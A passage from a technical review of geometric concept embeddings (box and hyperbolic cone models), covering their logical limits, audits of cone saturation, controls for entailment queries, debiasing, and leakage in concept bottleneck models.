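A strongly faithful embedding can't predict anything new, because every fact in it follows from the original statements. Bourgaux and colleagues therefore recommend strong faithfulness for the rules and only weak faithfulness for the facts. Leemhuis and Kutz add that weak faithfulness should apply to all the new statements together, because two statements can each be consistent with the knowledge base and still contradict each other.

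The failures that Bourgaux and colleagues found depended on the details of each method, so a better method might have avoided them. Leemhuis and Kutz proved that some of the limits apply to boxes in general. They considered any embedding that represents concepts as boxes, "and" as the overlap of two boxes, and an impossible concept as the empty set. Suppose nothing can be A, B and C at once, but one individual is both A and B, another is both B and C, and a third is both A and C. These statements are consistent, but no such embedding can satisfy them, regardless of its dimension or training, because boxes that all overlap in pairs must share a common point (Helly's property).

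In the plane, three ovals can overlap in pairs without sharing a common point, which three boxes cannot do. Bourgaux and colleagues point out that convex regions, which have no dents or holes, also have a limit, but that it depends on the number of dimensions. In 50 dimensions, it affects only rules stating that 52 or more concepts never all apply together, while the limit for boxes already affects such rules about three concepts.

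A box embedding can also exclude combinations that the knowledge base allows. Suppose a knowledge base states that there are no flying aquatic mammals, and its only individuals are a dolphin and a bat. The "mammal" box must then overlap with both "aquatic" and "flying", so the embedding can satisfy the rule only if "aquatic" and "flying" are disjoint. This rules out flying fish, and a query for P(flying|aquatic) would return 0, although neither the rule nor the facts imply this. Even without any individuals, the rule would force at least one of the three pairs of boxes to be disjoint.

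Some widely used ontologies appear to avoid the problem because they contain no exclusions. Leemhuis and Kutz give SNOMED, a terminology for clinical records, as an example, but note that developers often leave exclusions out because they focus more on hierarchies, not because the concepts overlap. An embedding could then give an impossible combination of concepts its own region without violating any written rule.

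Leemhuis and Kutz also describe how to check an ontology before training. Whenever the facts show that each pair of three concepts overlaps, the procedure adds an invented individual that belongs to all three. If the result contradicts a rule, no box embedding can satisfy the ontology. The full check must also include individuals that the rules imply but the facts do not name, such as the parent implied by "every child has a parent". They proved that the full check always finishes, but had not yet implemented it. They also leave open whether every ontology that passes has a box embedding, and how many dimensions it would need.

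These theorems concern exact boxes. Geng and Tang's smoothed boxes cannot satisfy even a rule that two concepts exclude each other, because smoothing never gives a probability of exactly 0. They can come very close to satisfying it, so for graded probabilities the size of the error matters more than whether a rule holds exactly.

### A logic that boxes can represent

The problem does not arise in a logic that cannot express the troublesome rule. *BoxLitE* (Lourenço, Morgan et al., 2026) uses such a logic, called DL-Lite^H. Its rules can state that every dolphin is a mammal, that no dolphin is a fish, or that one relation implies another, as "is the mother of" implies "is a parent of". They cannot join two concepts with "and" in their conditions, so they cannot state that nothing that is both aquatic and a mammal can fly.

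Lourenço and colleagues proved that every consistent knowledge base in this logic has a faithful box embedding. Their construction also gives strong faithfulness and entailment closure, so the embedding satisfies exactly the statements that follow from the knowledge base.

To handle rules such as "no dolphin is a fish", the embedding replaces the true complement of a box with another box. In one dimension, suppose the space for individuals runs from −4 to 4 and the box for a concept runs from L to U. Ignoring a tiny margin, the complement box runs from −4 − L to 4 − U. If "mammal" runs from −4 to −1, "not mammal" runs from 0 to 5. An animal at −3 is a mammal and one at 2 is not. An animal at −0.5 lies in neither box, so the embedding leaves its status unknown.

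The proof also gives a number of dimensions that is always sufficient, which for rules alone is one per concept plus three per relation. With GQA's 68 concepts and a single relation, that would be 71, compared with the 50 that Geng and Tang use. Including facts about each of the 78,898 objects in the GQA training set would raise the number to 78,970. Many knowledge bases need far fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee that a small space will be enough.

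Lourenço and colleagues also train the boxes differently, treating the rules as hard constraints and including the facts in the loss. The trained boxes therefore satisfy every rule but may violate some of the facts. A box space fitted to counts is not guaranteed to satisfy every rule, because a relation that should have a probability of 1 is only one of many training targets.

The theorem does not extend to graded probabilities. It can guarantee that the "dolphin" box lies inside the "mammal" box, which makes P(mammal|dolphin) equal to 1. But the rules contain no frequencies, so the embedding is equally faithful whether the "dolphin" box fills 1 per cent of the "mammal" box or 90 per cent.

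## Testing whether containment reflects a learned relation

One concept's region can lie inside another's because the model has learned a relation between them, or because the outer region is so large that it contains nearly everything. A query returns a value close to 1 in both cases.

### Large boxes and wide cones

Suppose that in a collection of furniture photographs, 95 per cent of the objects are indoors and half are wooden. In a box space of volume 1, the "indoors" box has a volume of 0.95, which leaves only 0.05 outside it. Even if all of that remainder belonged to the "wooden" box, P(indoors|wooden) would be 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. In general,

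P(A|B) ≥ 1 − (1 − P(A)) / P(B)

so a very frequent concept scores high given any other common concept, however the two are related. The limit says little about rare concepts, but a small box placed without regard to "indoors" would still usually land inside it.

An entailment cone should contain the concepts that fall under a general concept. It has no volume to compare with the whole space, but its width similarly affects how much it contains. A narrow cone contains only points that lie almost straight outwards from the general concept, while a cone that opens to 90 degrees on each side of its axis is a half-space, which contains everything on one side of a flat boundary.

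### What three hyperbolic models were meant to encode

*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (Kim, Kim and Jang, 2026) audits the MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP families of vision-language models. Each model has an image network and a text network that map their inputs into the same hyperbolic space, where general concepts are meant to lie near the centre and specific ones farther out.

A caption counts as more general than the photograph it describes, because it could also describe other photographs. MERU's training therefore pushes each photograph into its caption's cone. HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP also train on crops of single objects, each with a short region caption. A region caption's cone should contain both the crop and the full caption, and a crop's cone should contain the full photograph, because the photograph adds context.

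All three families set the angle between a cone's axis and its side by the same rule:

angle = arcsin(min(1, 2K / (√c × ρ)))

Here c is the curvature strength, ρ is the length of the concept's vector, and K is fixed at 0.1. With c = 0.1 and a length of 1.26, √c × ρ is about 0.4 and the angle is 30 degrees. Dividing the curvature by four, or halving the length, lowers the product to 0.2 and opens the cone to 90 degrees. An image at 60 degrees from the axis would be outside the first cone and inside the second. Kim and colleagues call a cone saturated once it reaches 90 degrees, which happens whenever the product is 0.2 or less.

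The same product, u, measures how far the space departs from flat geometry at that distance from the centre. Curvature stretches distances there by a factor of u/arcsinh(u), a stretch of 10 per cent at u = 0.84. Across the seven released checkpoints (saved versions of the trained models), the largest u for any image was 0.37, a stretch of about 2 per cent. The space these models use is therefore almost flat, and their text cones are saturated or nearly so.

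A flat space can still store a hierarchy, as order embeddings do, so Kim and colleagues tested for order separately. They paired each of 100 object classes from the image dataset CIFAR-100 with its broader group and counted how often the specific class had the longer vector. They then shuffled the pairs 10,000 times. If specific words simply tend to have longer vectors, shuffled pairs will pass nearly as often as true ones.

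No released model did detectably better on true pairs than on shuffled ones. The largest gap was about 5 percentage points, and it favoured the shuffled pairs. To measure the test's sensitivity, Kim and colleagues planted artificial effects of known size. The test detected an effect in 80 per cent of trials only when the effect was about 13.5 points, so it could easily have missed a weaker order.

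Comparing true pairs with shuffled ones can also hide a real order. In an artificial tree where every child lay farther out than its parent, true pairs passed 100 per cent of the time and shuffled pairs 80 per cent. If every specific concept lay farther out than every general one, both kinds of pair would pass 100 per cent of the time.

### Lowering violations by widening cones

The entailment loss penalises a pair by the angle by which the specific item lies outside the cone. Training can reduce this penalty by moving the item or by widening the cone, and lowering the curvature widens every cone. *Embedding Geometries of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training* (Chou and Alam, 2024) had already reported that the learned curvature falls to the lowest value allowed.

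Kim and colleagues measured how each part of the loss affected the curvature in six training runs. While the curvature fell from 1.0 to its lower limit of 0.1, the entailment loss pushed it down at every step they checked. After weighting, this push was typically 10 to 140 times as strong as that of the contrastive loss, which draws matching images and captions together.

Without the entailment loss, the curvature still reached the limit, but it took about 10,000 steps instead of about 7,400. The shortcut therefore speeds up the collapse but is not its only cause.

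When Kim and colleagues lowered the limit to 0.001 and retrained HyCoCLIP, the curvature fell to about 0.009, but the image vectors became three times as long, so u hardly changed. The limit was therefore not the reason the models stayed close to flat.

### Matching captions with the wrong images

A low rate of violations could mean that the cones contain the right items or that they contain everything. To tell these apart, Kim and colleagues took 256 examples and measured the percentage of cases in which a cone contained its own match, then repeated the measurement after assigning the matches at random.

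| Model | Cone | Should contain | Own match | Random match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERU, released | Full caption | Photograph | 35.2 | 4.7 |
| HyCoCLIP, released | Full caption | Photograph | 99.6 | 2.8 |
| HyCoCLIP, released | Region caption | Crop | 99.6 | 42.4 |
| HyCoCLIP, released | Crop | Photograph | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HyCoCLIP, lower curvature limit | Full caption | Photograph | 100 | 100 |
| HyCoCLIP, lower curvature limit | Region caption | Crop | 100 | 100 |

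In the released HyCoCLIP, the cones of full captions and region captions contain their own images equally often, but a full caption's cone also contains about 7 of the other 255 photographs, while a region caption's cone contains about 108 of the other 255 crops. Some of those crops may be correct matches, since a phrase such as "a man" fits many pictures. In the model retrained with a lower curvature limit, every caption's cone contains every image, so containment doesn't show whether a caption and an image match.

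The full captions also show that a saturated cone need not contain everything. In a nearly flat space, an image at distance r from the centre lies inside a caption's half-space if r × cos θ exceeds the length of the caption's vector, where θ is the angle between the two vectors. If the caption is at 0.5 and the image is at 0.64, θ must be below 39 degrees. If the image is at 2, θ only has to be below 76 degrees. Longer image vectors can therefore make a selective half-space contain almost any image.

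A gap between true and random matches does not prove that a model has learned an order from general to specific. The contrastive loss also aligns the directions of matching captions and images, which would produce a gap without any hierarchy. Reversing the pair does not prove it either. Captions almost never lay inside the cones of their photographs, but that would happen in any model that placed all text closer to the centre than all images.

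Benchmark scores don't reveal the problem either. The HyCoCLIP variant whose caption cones contained every image scored 0.7 to 1.6 points higher at matching images with text than the version with the original limit.

Kim and colleagues state that their results do not rule out hierarchy. They add that the 13.5-point figure measures sensitivity and is not an upper bound on what they missed. Some small signals remain, such as one MERU model giving specific classes slightly longer vectors within groups of related classes. The results also leave open whether K determines where the contraction stops, and whether other hyperbolic designs, training methods or data would work better.

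### Usable concepts from narrower cones

Cones can still be useful for classifying images. In *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026) built HypCBM, which uses HyCoCLIP's cones to detect concepts in an image and then predicts the image's class from those concepts alone. They found the same saturation at K = 0.1, where every concept's cone opened to 90 degrees, so they lowered K to 0.04 after training. They also removed roughly the most general fifth of the concepts, which had the shortest vectors. The widest remaining cone opens to about 70 degrees.

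If φ is the angle at which the image lies from the cone's axis and ω is the angle of the cone's side, the activation of a concept is

activation = max(0, η − φ/ω)

The constant η was 1.4 or 1.5 in most experiments. With η = 1.4 and a cone of 50 degrees, an image at 35 degrees gives an activation of 0.7. An image at 60 degrees is outside the cone but still gives 0.2, so "contained" is a looser condition here than lying inside the cone.

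The activations work well when a classifier may use only a few concepts. Limited to ten concepts on ImageNet, HypCBM classified 34.6 per cent of images correctly, compared with 15.5 per cent for cosine similarity on the same HyCoCLIP network. Without a fixed limit, the best accuracy was 58.1 per cent for HypCBM and 57.9 per cent for cosine similarity.

Uyterlinde and colleagues also checked how often a concept's parent was active when the concept itself was. For example, "building" should be active whenever "school" is. On a collection of scenes, the rate was 84 per cent for cones and 44 per cent for cosine similarity. At the strictest setting, these rates fell to 17 and 5 per cent.

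The experiment matched the total number of active concepts, so the cones could not score well by activating every concept. But general concepts have wider cones, so they are active more often regardless of which specific concept is active. Replacing each parent with an unrelated concept of similar width would show how much of the 84 per cent comes from width alone.

The calibration of η does not test the order either, because Uyterlinde and colleagues kept only the WordNet pairs in which the parent's vector was already shorter than the child's. They compared these with random pairs.

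The advantage also seems to depend on more than hyperbolic space. With 50 concepts on the same scenes, the method reached 69.9 per cent with HyCoCLIP, 51.1 per cent with MERU and 51.7 per cent with ordinary CLIP, which is not hyperbolic. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they searched for images of broad categories: HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP did much better than CLIP, but MERU did not. Training on crops and region captions is a plausible reason, although neither comparison isolates its effect.

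### Changing the loss to prevent the collapse

*ARGENT* (Huynh, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies the same weakness in terms of vector length. At a curvature of 0.1, any concept with a vector shorter than about 0.63 has a saturated cone, so training can satisfy the loss by shrinking the vectors.

The ARGENT model removes the cone's width from the loss and penalises the angle φ directly, so widening a cone no longer lowers the loss. A second penalty, ‖x‖² − log‖x‖, discourages very short or very long vectors and is lowest at a length of about 0.71.

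To test the result, Huynh and colleagues convert the angle φ to a score of 1 − 2φ/π, with a minimum of 0. They call this score an entailment probability, but it is a rescaled angle and does not estimate a frequency. Each of 522 photographs has four correct captions, from very general to detailed. The table gives the AUC for separating the correct captions from incorrect ones.

| Medium-sized model | AUC, % |
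|---|---|
| MERU | 55.5 |
| HyCoCLIP | 97.2 |
| ARGENT | 99.4 |

The new loss made a larger difference to MERU, raising one model's AUC from 73.5 to 95.5 per cent in a smaller experiment. This is good evidence that the loss improves the angles between photographs and their captions, though the test measures the same angle that the loss reduces.

The incorrect captions are all detailed, while the correct ones range from general to detailed. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model would reject "people" for a photograph of an empty street. Kim and colleagues could not audit ARGENT because its code and trained models were unavailable, and they consider it an open question whether such a loss produces a working hierarchy or only better alignment.

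ARGENT's entailment loss uses only matching pairs. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models*, point out that this never penalises false containment, so the text "apple" may contain an image of a rocket. Their model, AURORA, also trains on mismatched pairs, pushing the two items in each pair out of each other's cones. A specific item counts as contained only if it lies farther from the centre than the general one by at least θ/β, where θ is the angle between them at the centre and β is a constant.

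The smaller version of AURORA had the highest accuracy on 13 of 16 classification datasets, ahead of ARGENT and HyCoCLIP on most. However, Luo and colleagues compare only directions in these tests, so the accuracy does not show that the cones contain the right things.

### Controls for a pairwise query

Each way a model could score high without learning the relation suggests a control. The table lists five controls and shows which ones appear in two published tests of box spaces.

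| Control | What it can expose | Geng and Tang, GQA | Mei and colleagues, birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional P(A) | A is common everywhere | No | No |
| Shuffled pairs | A scores high given anything | Only in training | Yes |
| Reversed pair | Similarity without direction | No | Yes, with little weight |
| Pairs held out of training | Recall of fitted values | No | Partly |
| Negatives matched for generality | Any general concept scores high | No | No |

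The simplest control is to compare the conditional probability with the concept's unconditional probability. Geng and Tang report 0.244 for "parked" given "car", which is hard to interpret without the share of all objects labelled "parked". Their definition of a concept's probability does not give this baseline, because it divides by the number of labels rather than objects. Every object in CLEVR has four labels, so "metal" makes up an eighth of the labels although half the objects are metal. Comparing the 0.5 for "metal" given "cube" with an eighth would wrongly suggest a strong association between the two.

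Cones have no P(A), so shuffled pairs provide their baseline. For region captions, that baseline is the 42.4 per cent for random crops. For boxes, the terms in the six GQA queries could be re-paired to make 30 others, such as "white" given "building". Geng and Tang include random pairs in training for GQA to prevent an "overly permissive representation", but their published queries do not show whether this worked.

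Testing the reversed pair is less informative for boxes, because the ratio of the scores in the two directions depends only on how common the concepts are. The test is mainly useful for cones, trained classifiers and language models, where no fixed relation links the two scores.

Testing on held-out pairs shows whether a space can predict a relation or only return a value it was fitted to. For boxes, both directions of a pair must be held out, because one direction can be calculated from the other and the two concepts' frequencies. Geng and Tang queried pairs whose probabilities they had counted and used as training targets. The WordNet tests of box embeddings do hold out pairs, but many of these can be inferred by chaining training pairs, so success on them may show only that containment is transitive. Mei and colleagues included birds new to the system, but some of the sentences introducing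 them stated the relation.

Levy and colleagues found that classifiers of word pairs had learned which words are typical general terms. Matched negatives guard against this error. For the true pair "songbird" given "vireo", a matched negative would replace "songbird" with an unrelated group of about the same size. Geng and Tang come close to this when training on CLEVR by using only negatives from the same family, such as "red" and "blue", which are equally common.

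This control matters in the bird test because 200 of its 366 concepts are individual kinds of bird, which are never the general term in a true pair. A score of 1 for every pair with a group as the general term, and 0 for the rest, would not depend on the other concept but would still have an AUC of about 0.78. Ranking the groups by size would raise it further. The boxes scored 0.855, so much of that result could come from the system giving larger groups larger boxes, without learning which birds belong to which group.

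## Whether the concept space speaks for the model that uses it

A concept space could pass all these controls and still poorly reflect how the system classifies photographs. The stored probability of 0.043 for "orange" given "bus" describes Geng and Tang's labels. The network that later judges whether a particular bus is orange can make mistakes that do not appear in the boxes. Linear probes are applied to the network itself, but amnesic probing showed that they can find information the network does not use.

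### Where the boxes enter a prediction

The model uses the concept boxes to classify photographs. Its score for "orange" is the share of a photograph's box that lies inside the "orange" box, so moving the "orange" box changes the score. By contrast, deleting a linear probe does not change the network it probes.

However, this calculation compares a photograph with one concept at a time, so it never uses the overlap between two concept boxes, which an entailment query measures. The two tasks on which Geng and Tang test the system don't use that overlap either. The system answers questions about CLEVR scenes by picking the best-matching colour, shape, material and size for each object and passing them to a fixed program, which gets 96.5 per cent of the answers right. It decides whether a sentence matches an image by measuring the overlap between the sentence's box and the image's box, without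 using the concept boxes.

The relation between two concepts can still restrict the predictions. If the "dog" box lies wholly inside the "animal" box, no photograph can score higher for "dog" than for "animal", because any part of the photograph's box that is inside "dog" is also inside "animal". This holds for smoothed boxes too. But a stored value between 0 and 1 barely restricts the predictions. The network could place every bus, or none, in the small part of the "bus" box that overlaps "orange", and the query would still return 0.043.

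Training can even push the scores away from the stored values. For attributes, the loss multiplies the penalty for missing a correct label by a weight w. Suppose a photograph clearly shows a bus but is too dark to reveal its colour. If a share p of such buses are orange, the score that gives the lowest average loss is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

When p = 0.043, the best score is 0.043 with a weight of 1 and 0.31 with a weight of 10. The larger weight helps the network learn rare attributes, but the scores no longer match the frequencies in the labels. A suitable cut-off can compensate for the weight when the system makes a yes-or-no decision.

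### Withholding the pretrained space

The best evidence that the finished space helps the network is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributes. Geng and Tang gave the image model new boxes in random positions and trained the boxes and the model together. Over five runs, this version learned more slowly than the one that started with finished boxes.

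The result shows that fitting the boxes first helps. It doesn't show that the relations between concepts are the reason, because the model without finished boxes was trained on targets that kept changing. That model also received the same label counts, since its combined loss fitted the boxes to them. The experiment therefore compares learning the relations beforehand with learning them while training the model.

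One control would be to assign the finished boxes to the wrong concepts, for example by giving "snow" the box for "bus". The boxes would be just as stable during training, but they would encode the wrong relations between concepts. If the model learned more slowly with these boxes than with the correct ones, the relations would be a likely cause.

The image model converged faster than the baseline, an ordinary classifier built on the same image network, but this is weaker evidence. Geng and Tang gave the classifier three new layers to train on top of that network and the image model only one, which may explain some of the difference. By the end of training, the two models' accuracy on categories differed by at most 0.3 points on GQA and COCO, so an ordinary classifier can reach about the same accuracy without stored relations.

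### Comparing stored relations with the network's outputs

A direct test would run the projection model on many photographs, count how often it outputs "orange" among those it labels "bus", and compare the result with the stored value. This is a co-firing rate computed from the system's own outputs instead of from probes. It should include the network's mistakes, because the test is meant to measure what the network does.

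Suppose the boxes store a probability of 0.1 for "orange" given "bus", and the test collection contains 100 buses, 10 of them orange. The network recognises all 100 buses but labels 30 of them orange, because it mistakes some yellow school buses for orange ones.

| Source | P(orange\|bus) |
|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.10 |
| Labels on the test photographs | 0.10 |
| Network's outputs on the test photographs | 0.30 |

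Someone who only queried the concept space would underestimate by a factor of three how often the network calls a bus orange. Judging whether the network is wrong also requires the labels on the test photographs. If those labels also gave a rate of 0.30, the photographs would come from a place with more orange buses, and the network would be right.

The test needs enough photographs to measure the rate precisely. With photographs of 100 buses, a measured rate of 0.30 has a margin of error of about 0.09. Measuring a rate of 0.043 to within 0.01 would take about 1,600 buses.

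The boxes and the network could each have learned the relation from the same labels, so agreement between them would not prove that the network uses the stored relation. A stronger test would be to fit a second set of boxes to altered counts and train a second projection model on the same photographs with their original labels. If the second model's outputs moved towards the altered value, the stored relation would have influenced them. This would be an intervention on the system, like Sakata and colleagues' edits to latent vectors.

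Geng and Tang report neither test, and it is possible that nobody has yet run them on a box space. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define a related measure for other models. Their interconcept leakage score compares how closely two concepts are related in a model's outputs and in the labels:

ICL = max(0, I(Â, B̂)/√(H(Â)H(B̂)) − I(A, B)/√(H(A)H(B)))

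A and B are the labels, Â and B̂ are the model's outputs, and H measures the uncertainty about each. I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. The score is above 0 if the outputs are more closely related to each other than the labels are.

This score can miss a serious disagreement, because mutual information is symmetric and doesn't show whether two concepts tend to occur together or apart. Suppose half the objects are large and half are metal. If the probability of "metal" given "large" is 0.8 in the labels and 0.2 in the model's outputs, the mutual information is 0.28 bits in both cases. The score is 0, although the model has reversed the relation. Comparing the conditional probabilities would reveal the error.

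### Setting equal probabilities for "monarch"

Geng and Tang propose correcting a gender bias in "monarch" by having a user specify equal entailment probabilities for its pairs with "male" and "female". They report no experiment on this, and none of their image vocabularies contains "monarch".

They also don't specify which direction should be equal. Suppose a collection has labels for 600 men, 80 of them monarchs, and 400 women, 20 of them monarchs. A user could set the probabilities of "male" and "female" given "monarch" to 0.5 each. If the numbers of men, women and monarchs stay the same, the probability of "monarch" is then 0.083 (50/600) given "male" and 0.125 (50/400) given "female". The user could instead set both of these to 0.1, but then the probability of "male" given "monarch" would be 0.6. Both directions can be equal only if there are as many men as women.

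Other concepts can also preserve the association between "monarch" and "male". Suppose 120 of the 1,000 people have beards, all of them men, and 40 of the bearded men are monarchs. After the user sets the probability of "male" given "monarch" to 0.5, the probability of "bearded" given "monarch" is still 0.4, more than three times the overall share of 0.12. "Monarch" therefore remains closely related to a concept that applies only to men.

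If 60 of the monarchs had beards, the edited value of 0.5 would contradict the other targets, because at least 60 per cent of monarchs would have to be male. No arrangement of boxes could satisfy both. The user would also have to change the probabilities for beards, and then look for other concepts with the same effect, such as "crown" or "uniform".

Even a successful edit might not change how the network treats photographs. The 80 photographs of male monarchs would keep their "male" labels, so a projection model retrained on them would still learn, correctly, to label them "male". But an auditor who repeated the query would get 0.5 only because a user had chosen that value. Without retraining, the model would still project photographs of monarchs to the old position of the "monarch" box and might recognise monarchs less well.

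### Gender in word vectors after debiasing

Research on word vectors shows that much of an association can survive this kind of correction. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias. One estimates a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she", removes it from words that should be neutral, and places those words at equal distances from both members of each pair. The other trains the vectors so that most gender information is in the last entry, which users can then leave out.

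Both methods greatly reduce the bias as measured along the gender direction. For example, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which had the same bias. Debiasing changes how neutral words relate to gendered ones but leaves most neutral words about as similar to each other as before.

To measure what remained, Gonen and Goldberg sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters using only their vectors, then checked whether the clusters matched the words' original bias. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. The table gives the percentage of words that each test assigned to the correct gender, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

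| Method | Clusters, ordinary vectors | Clusters, debiased | Classifier, ordinary vectors | Classifier, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a direction | 99.9 | 92.5 | 98.3 | 88.9 |
| Leaving out the last entry | 100 | 85.6 | 98.7 | 96.5 |

These words had the strongest bias to begin with, so gender would probably be harder to recover for typical words. But strongly biased words matter most in practice. Gonen and Goldberg warn that a program for screening job applications could learn to favour men from stereotyped words in their CVs, even if it had no access to the applicants' gender.

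Later methods remove far more, aiming to prevent any classifier, including a nonlinear one, from recovering the concept. A drawback, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) points out, is that strong erasure often has to neutralise a large part of the latent space. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) came close to removing gender completely on a collection of short biographies. Three kinds of newly trained classifier identified the person's gender 54.3 to 56.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.7 per cent for always guessing the more common gender. They could still identify the person's profession in 73 to 75 per cent of cases. In another test in the same paper, detection of the concept was still up to 7 points better than guessing.

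These methods transform the whole vector and then check the result with new classifiers. Setting two probabilities equal in a box space is closer to the debiasing that Gonen and Goldberg criticised, because it corrects only the relation being measured.

### Relations computed from the predicting model

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts from an input and then predicts a class from those concepts. For example, a bird classifier might detect a yellow breast and a black crown, then use them to predict the species. The concept outputs come from the working model, so relations calculated from them avoid any mismatch between a stored table and a separately trained network.

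Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed such a model to provide conditional probabilities between concepts. It uses three networks, each of which assigns a number called an energy to a combination. The better the combination fits together, the lower its energy. The total for an image x, a set of concepts c and a class y is

E(x, c, y) = E_class(x, y) + 0.3 × E_concept(x, c) + 0.3 × E_global(c, y)

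The global network learns which concepts go together and which go with each class. To classify an image, a program searches for the combination of concepts and class with the lowest total energy.

Applying a softmax to the negative energies gives probabilities. For example, if the concept network assigns an energy of 1 to the presence of a yellow breast and 3 to its absence, the probability that the breast is yellow is e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 0.88.

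Computing the probability of "black bill" given "black crown" requires a much larger sum, over every image, every class and every combination of the remaining concepts. With 112 concepts, there are 2¹¹⁰ combinations, or about 10³³, far too many to list. Xu and colleagues used what they call a "hard version", in which the outputs are 0 or 1. This probably amounts to counting how often the model predicts the two concepts together, which would make the result a co-firing rate.

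On 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, the model's conditional probabilities for 20 of the concepts differed from those in the labels by 0.0017 on average. Within a single species, the average difference was 0.0096. Both are smaller than the average error of 0.02 in Geng and Tang's six GQA queries, but the bird labels are probably easier to match. A common version of the labels gives every photograph of a species the same concepts, so a model that recognises the species also gets all the relations right.

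The pattern of errors fits this explanation. The model got 97.3 per cent of individual concepts right, and it got all 112 right for 71.3 per cent of photographs. If its errors had been independent, that second figure would have been only about 5 per cent. The best competing model was nearly as accurate on individual concepts, at 96.5 per cent, but it got all of them right for only 39.6 per cent of photographs.

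These probabilities describe the concepts the model predicts, but the class network can also predict the class directly from the image. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) tested the design on pictures of fictional robots, whose type depends on known body parts. Their model predicted the type from the image until someone corrected a concept, and from the concepts after that, so the relations between its concepts did not explain its original predictions. Its accuracy was 87.3 per cent without corrections, 85.0 per cent when they corrected at most one concept per robot, and 91.0 per cent when they corrected all uncertain concepts.

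*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls such a route from the input to the class a bypass. Consistent with this, Xu and colleagues found that correcting concepts left their model with lower class accuracy than an ordinary bottleneck model. They attribute the difference to the ordinary model's stricter bottleneck.

### Concept leakage

Even without a bypass, a concept's score can carry information beyond the concept. This is called leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a tissue sample, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. Training can reward the model for encoding that information in the score for tumour grade.

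Suppose half the patients have a high-grade tumour and half need a certain treatment, with no relation between the two. A model could produce these scores:

| High grade? | Needs treatment? | Score for "high grade" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| No | No | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model's scores give the correct grade for every tumour. But the exact score also helps predict who needs treatment, even when the grade is known. A doctor who changed a score from 0.7 to 1 to confirm a high grade could unintentionally change the treatment recommendation.

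Parisini and colleagues measure this with a concepts-task leakage score:

CTL = max(0, I(Â, Y)/H(Y) − I(A, Y)/H(Y))

Y is the class the model has to predict. In the example, the grade contains no information about treatment and its score contains all of it, so the leakage score is 1, the maximum.

The problem can occur even in a model with perfect accuracy. Using images of simple shapes, Parisini and colleagues compared two models that both had an accuracy of 1.000 for concepts and for classes. They then replaced all the concept scores with the correct values. One model still matched a classifier trained on the correct values, but the other fell 67 points below it. The second model had been trained with a tenth of the weight on getting the concepts right.

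Skirzyński and colleagues used a simpler check, replacing a model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers. This should not affect a model that relies only on whether each concept applies. An ordinary bottleneck model trained on correct concept labels lost no accuracy. When another AI model had supplied the concept labels, accuracy fell by 11.3 points on the robots whose scores they replaced.

Correcting every concept had a larger effect on photographs of 25 bird species, though this was a single run. Accuracy rose from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent for a model trained on human labels, but fell from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent for one that took its concepts from an image-and-text model. Much of the second model's initial accuracy depended on information in its concept scores that the human labels didn't contain.

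But a low leakage score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. On the robot pictures, the energy-based model had the lowest concepts-task leakage of four designs, at 0.0017, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary bottleneck model. Skirzyński and colleagues explain that the energy-based model predicts from the image, which makes hiding information in the concepts unnecessary.

Learning the relations between concepts need not cause leakage either. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a model that represents these relations explicitly. One test shuffled the concept labels among the training images. This preserved the labels' relations to each other but made them unrelated to the images and their classes, so any success at predicting classes would have to come from leakage. The model showed no sign of leakage, while one trained without concept labels leaked strongly.

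Methods for measuring leakage still vary. In May 2026, Knab and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate it. *CBM-Bench*, a benchmark from November 2026, adopts the concepts-task score.

The risk of leakage in Geng and Tang's system depends on the task. For questions about CLEVR scenes, the program receives only each object's position and its chosen colour, shape, material and size, so the exact scores cannot pass on anything else. Matching images with sentences could allow much more leakage, because it compares two boxes of 100 numbers each. A photograph of a red cube can lie in many places within the overlap of "red" and "cube", and its exact position could encode something that no concept in the vocabulary describes.

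A researcher could adapt the check by Skirzyński and colleagues to this case by replacing each photograph's box with the overlap of the boxes for the concepts the system predicted, doing the same for each sentence, and measuring matching accuracy again. A large drop would suggest that matching depended on more than the named concepts.
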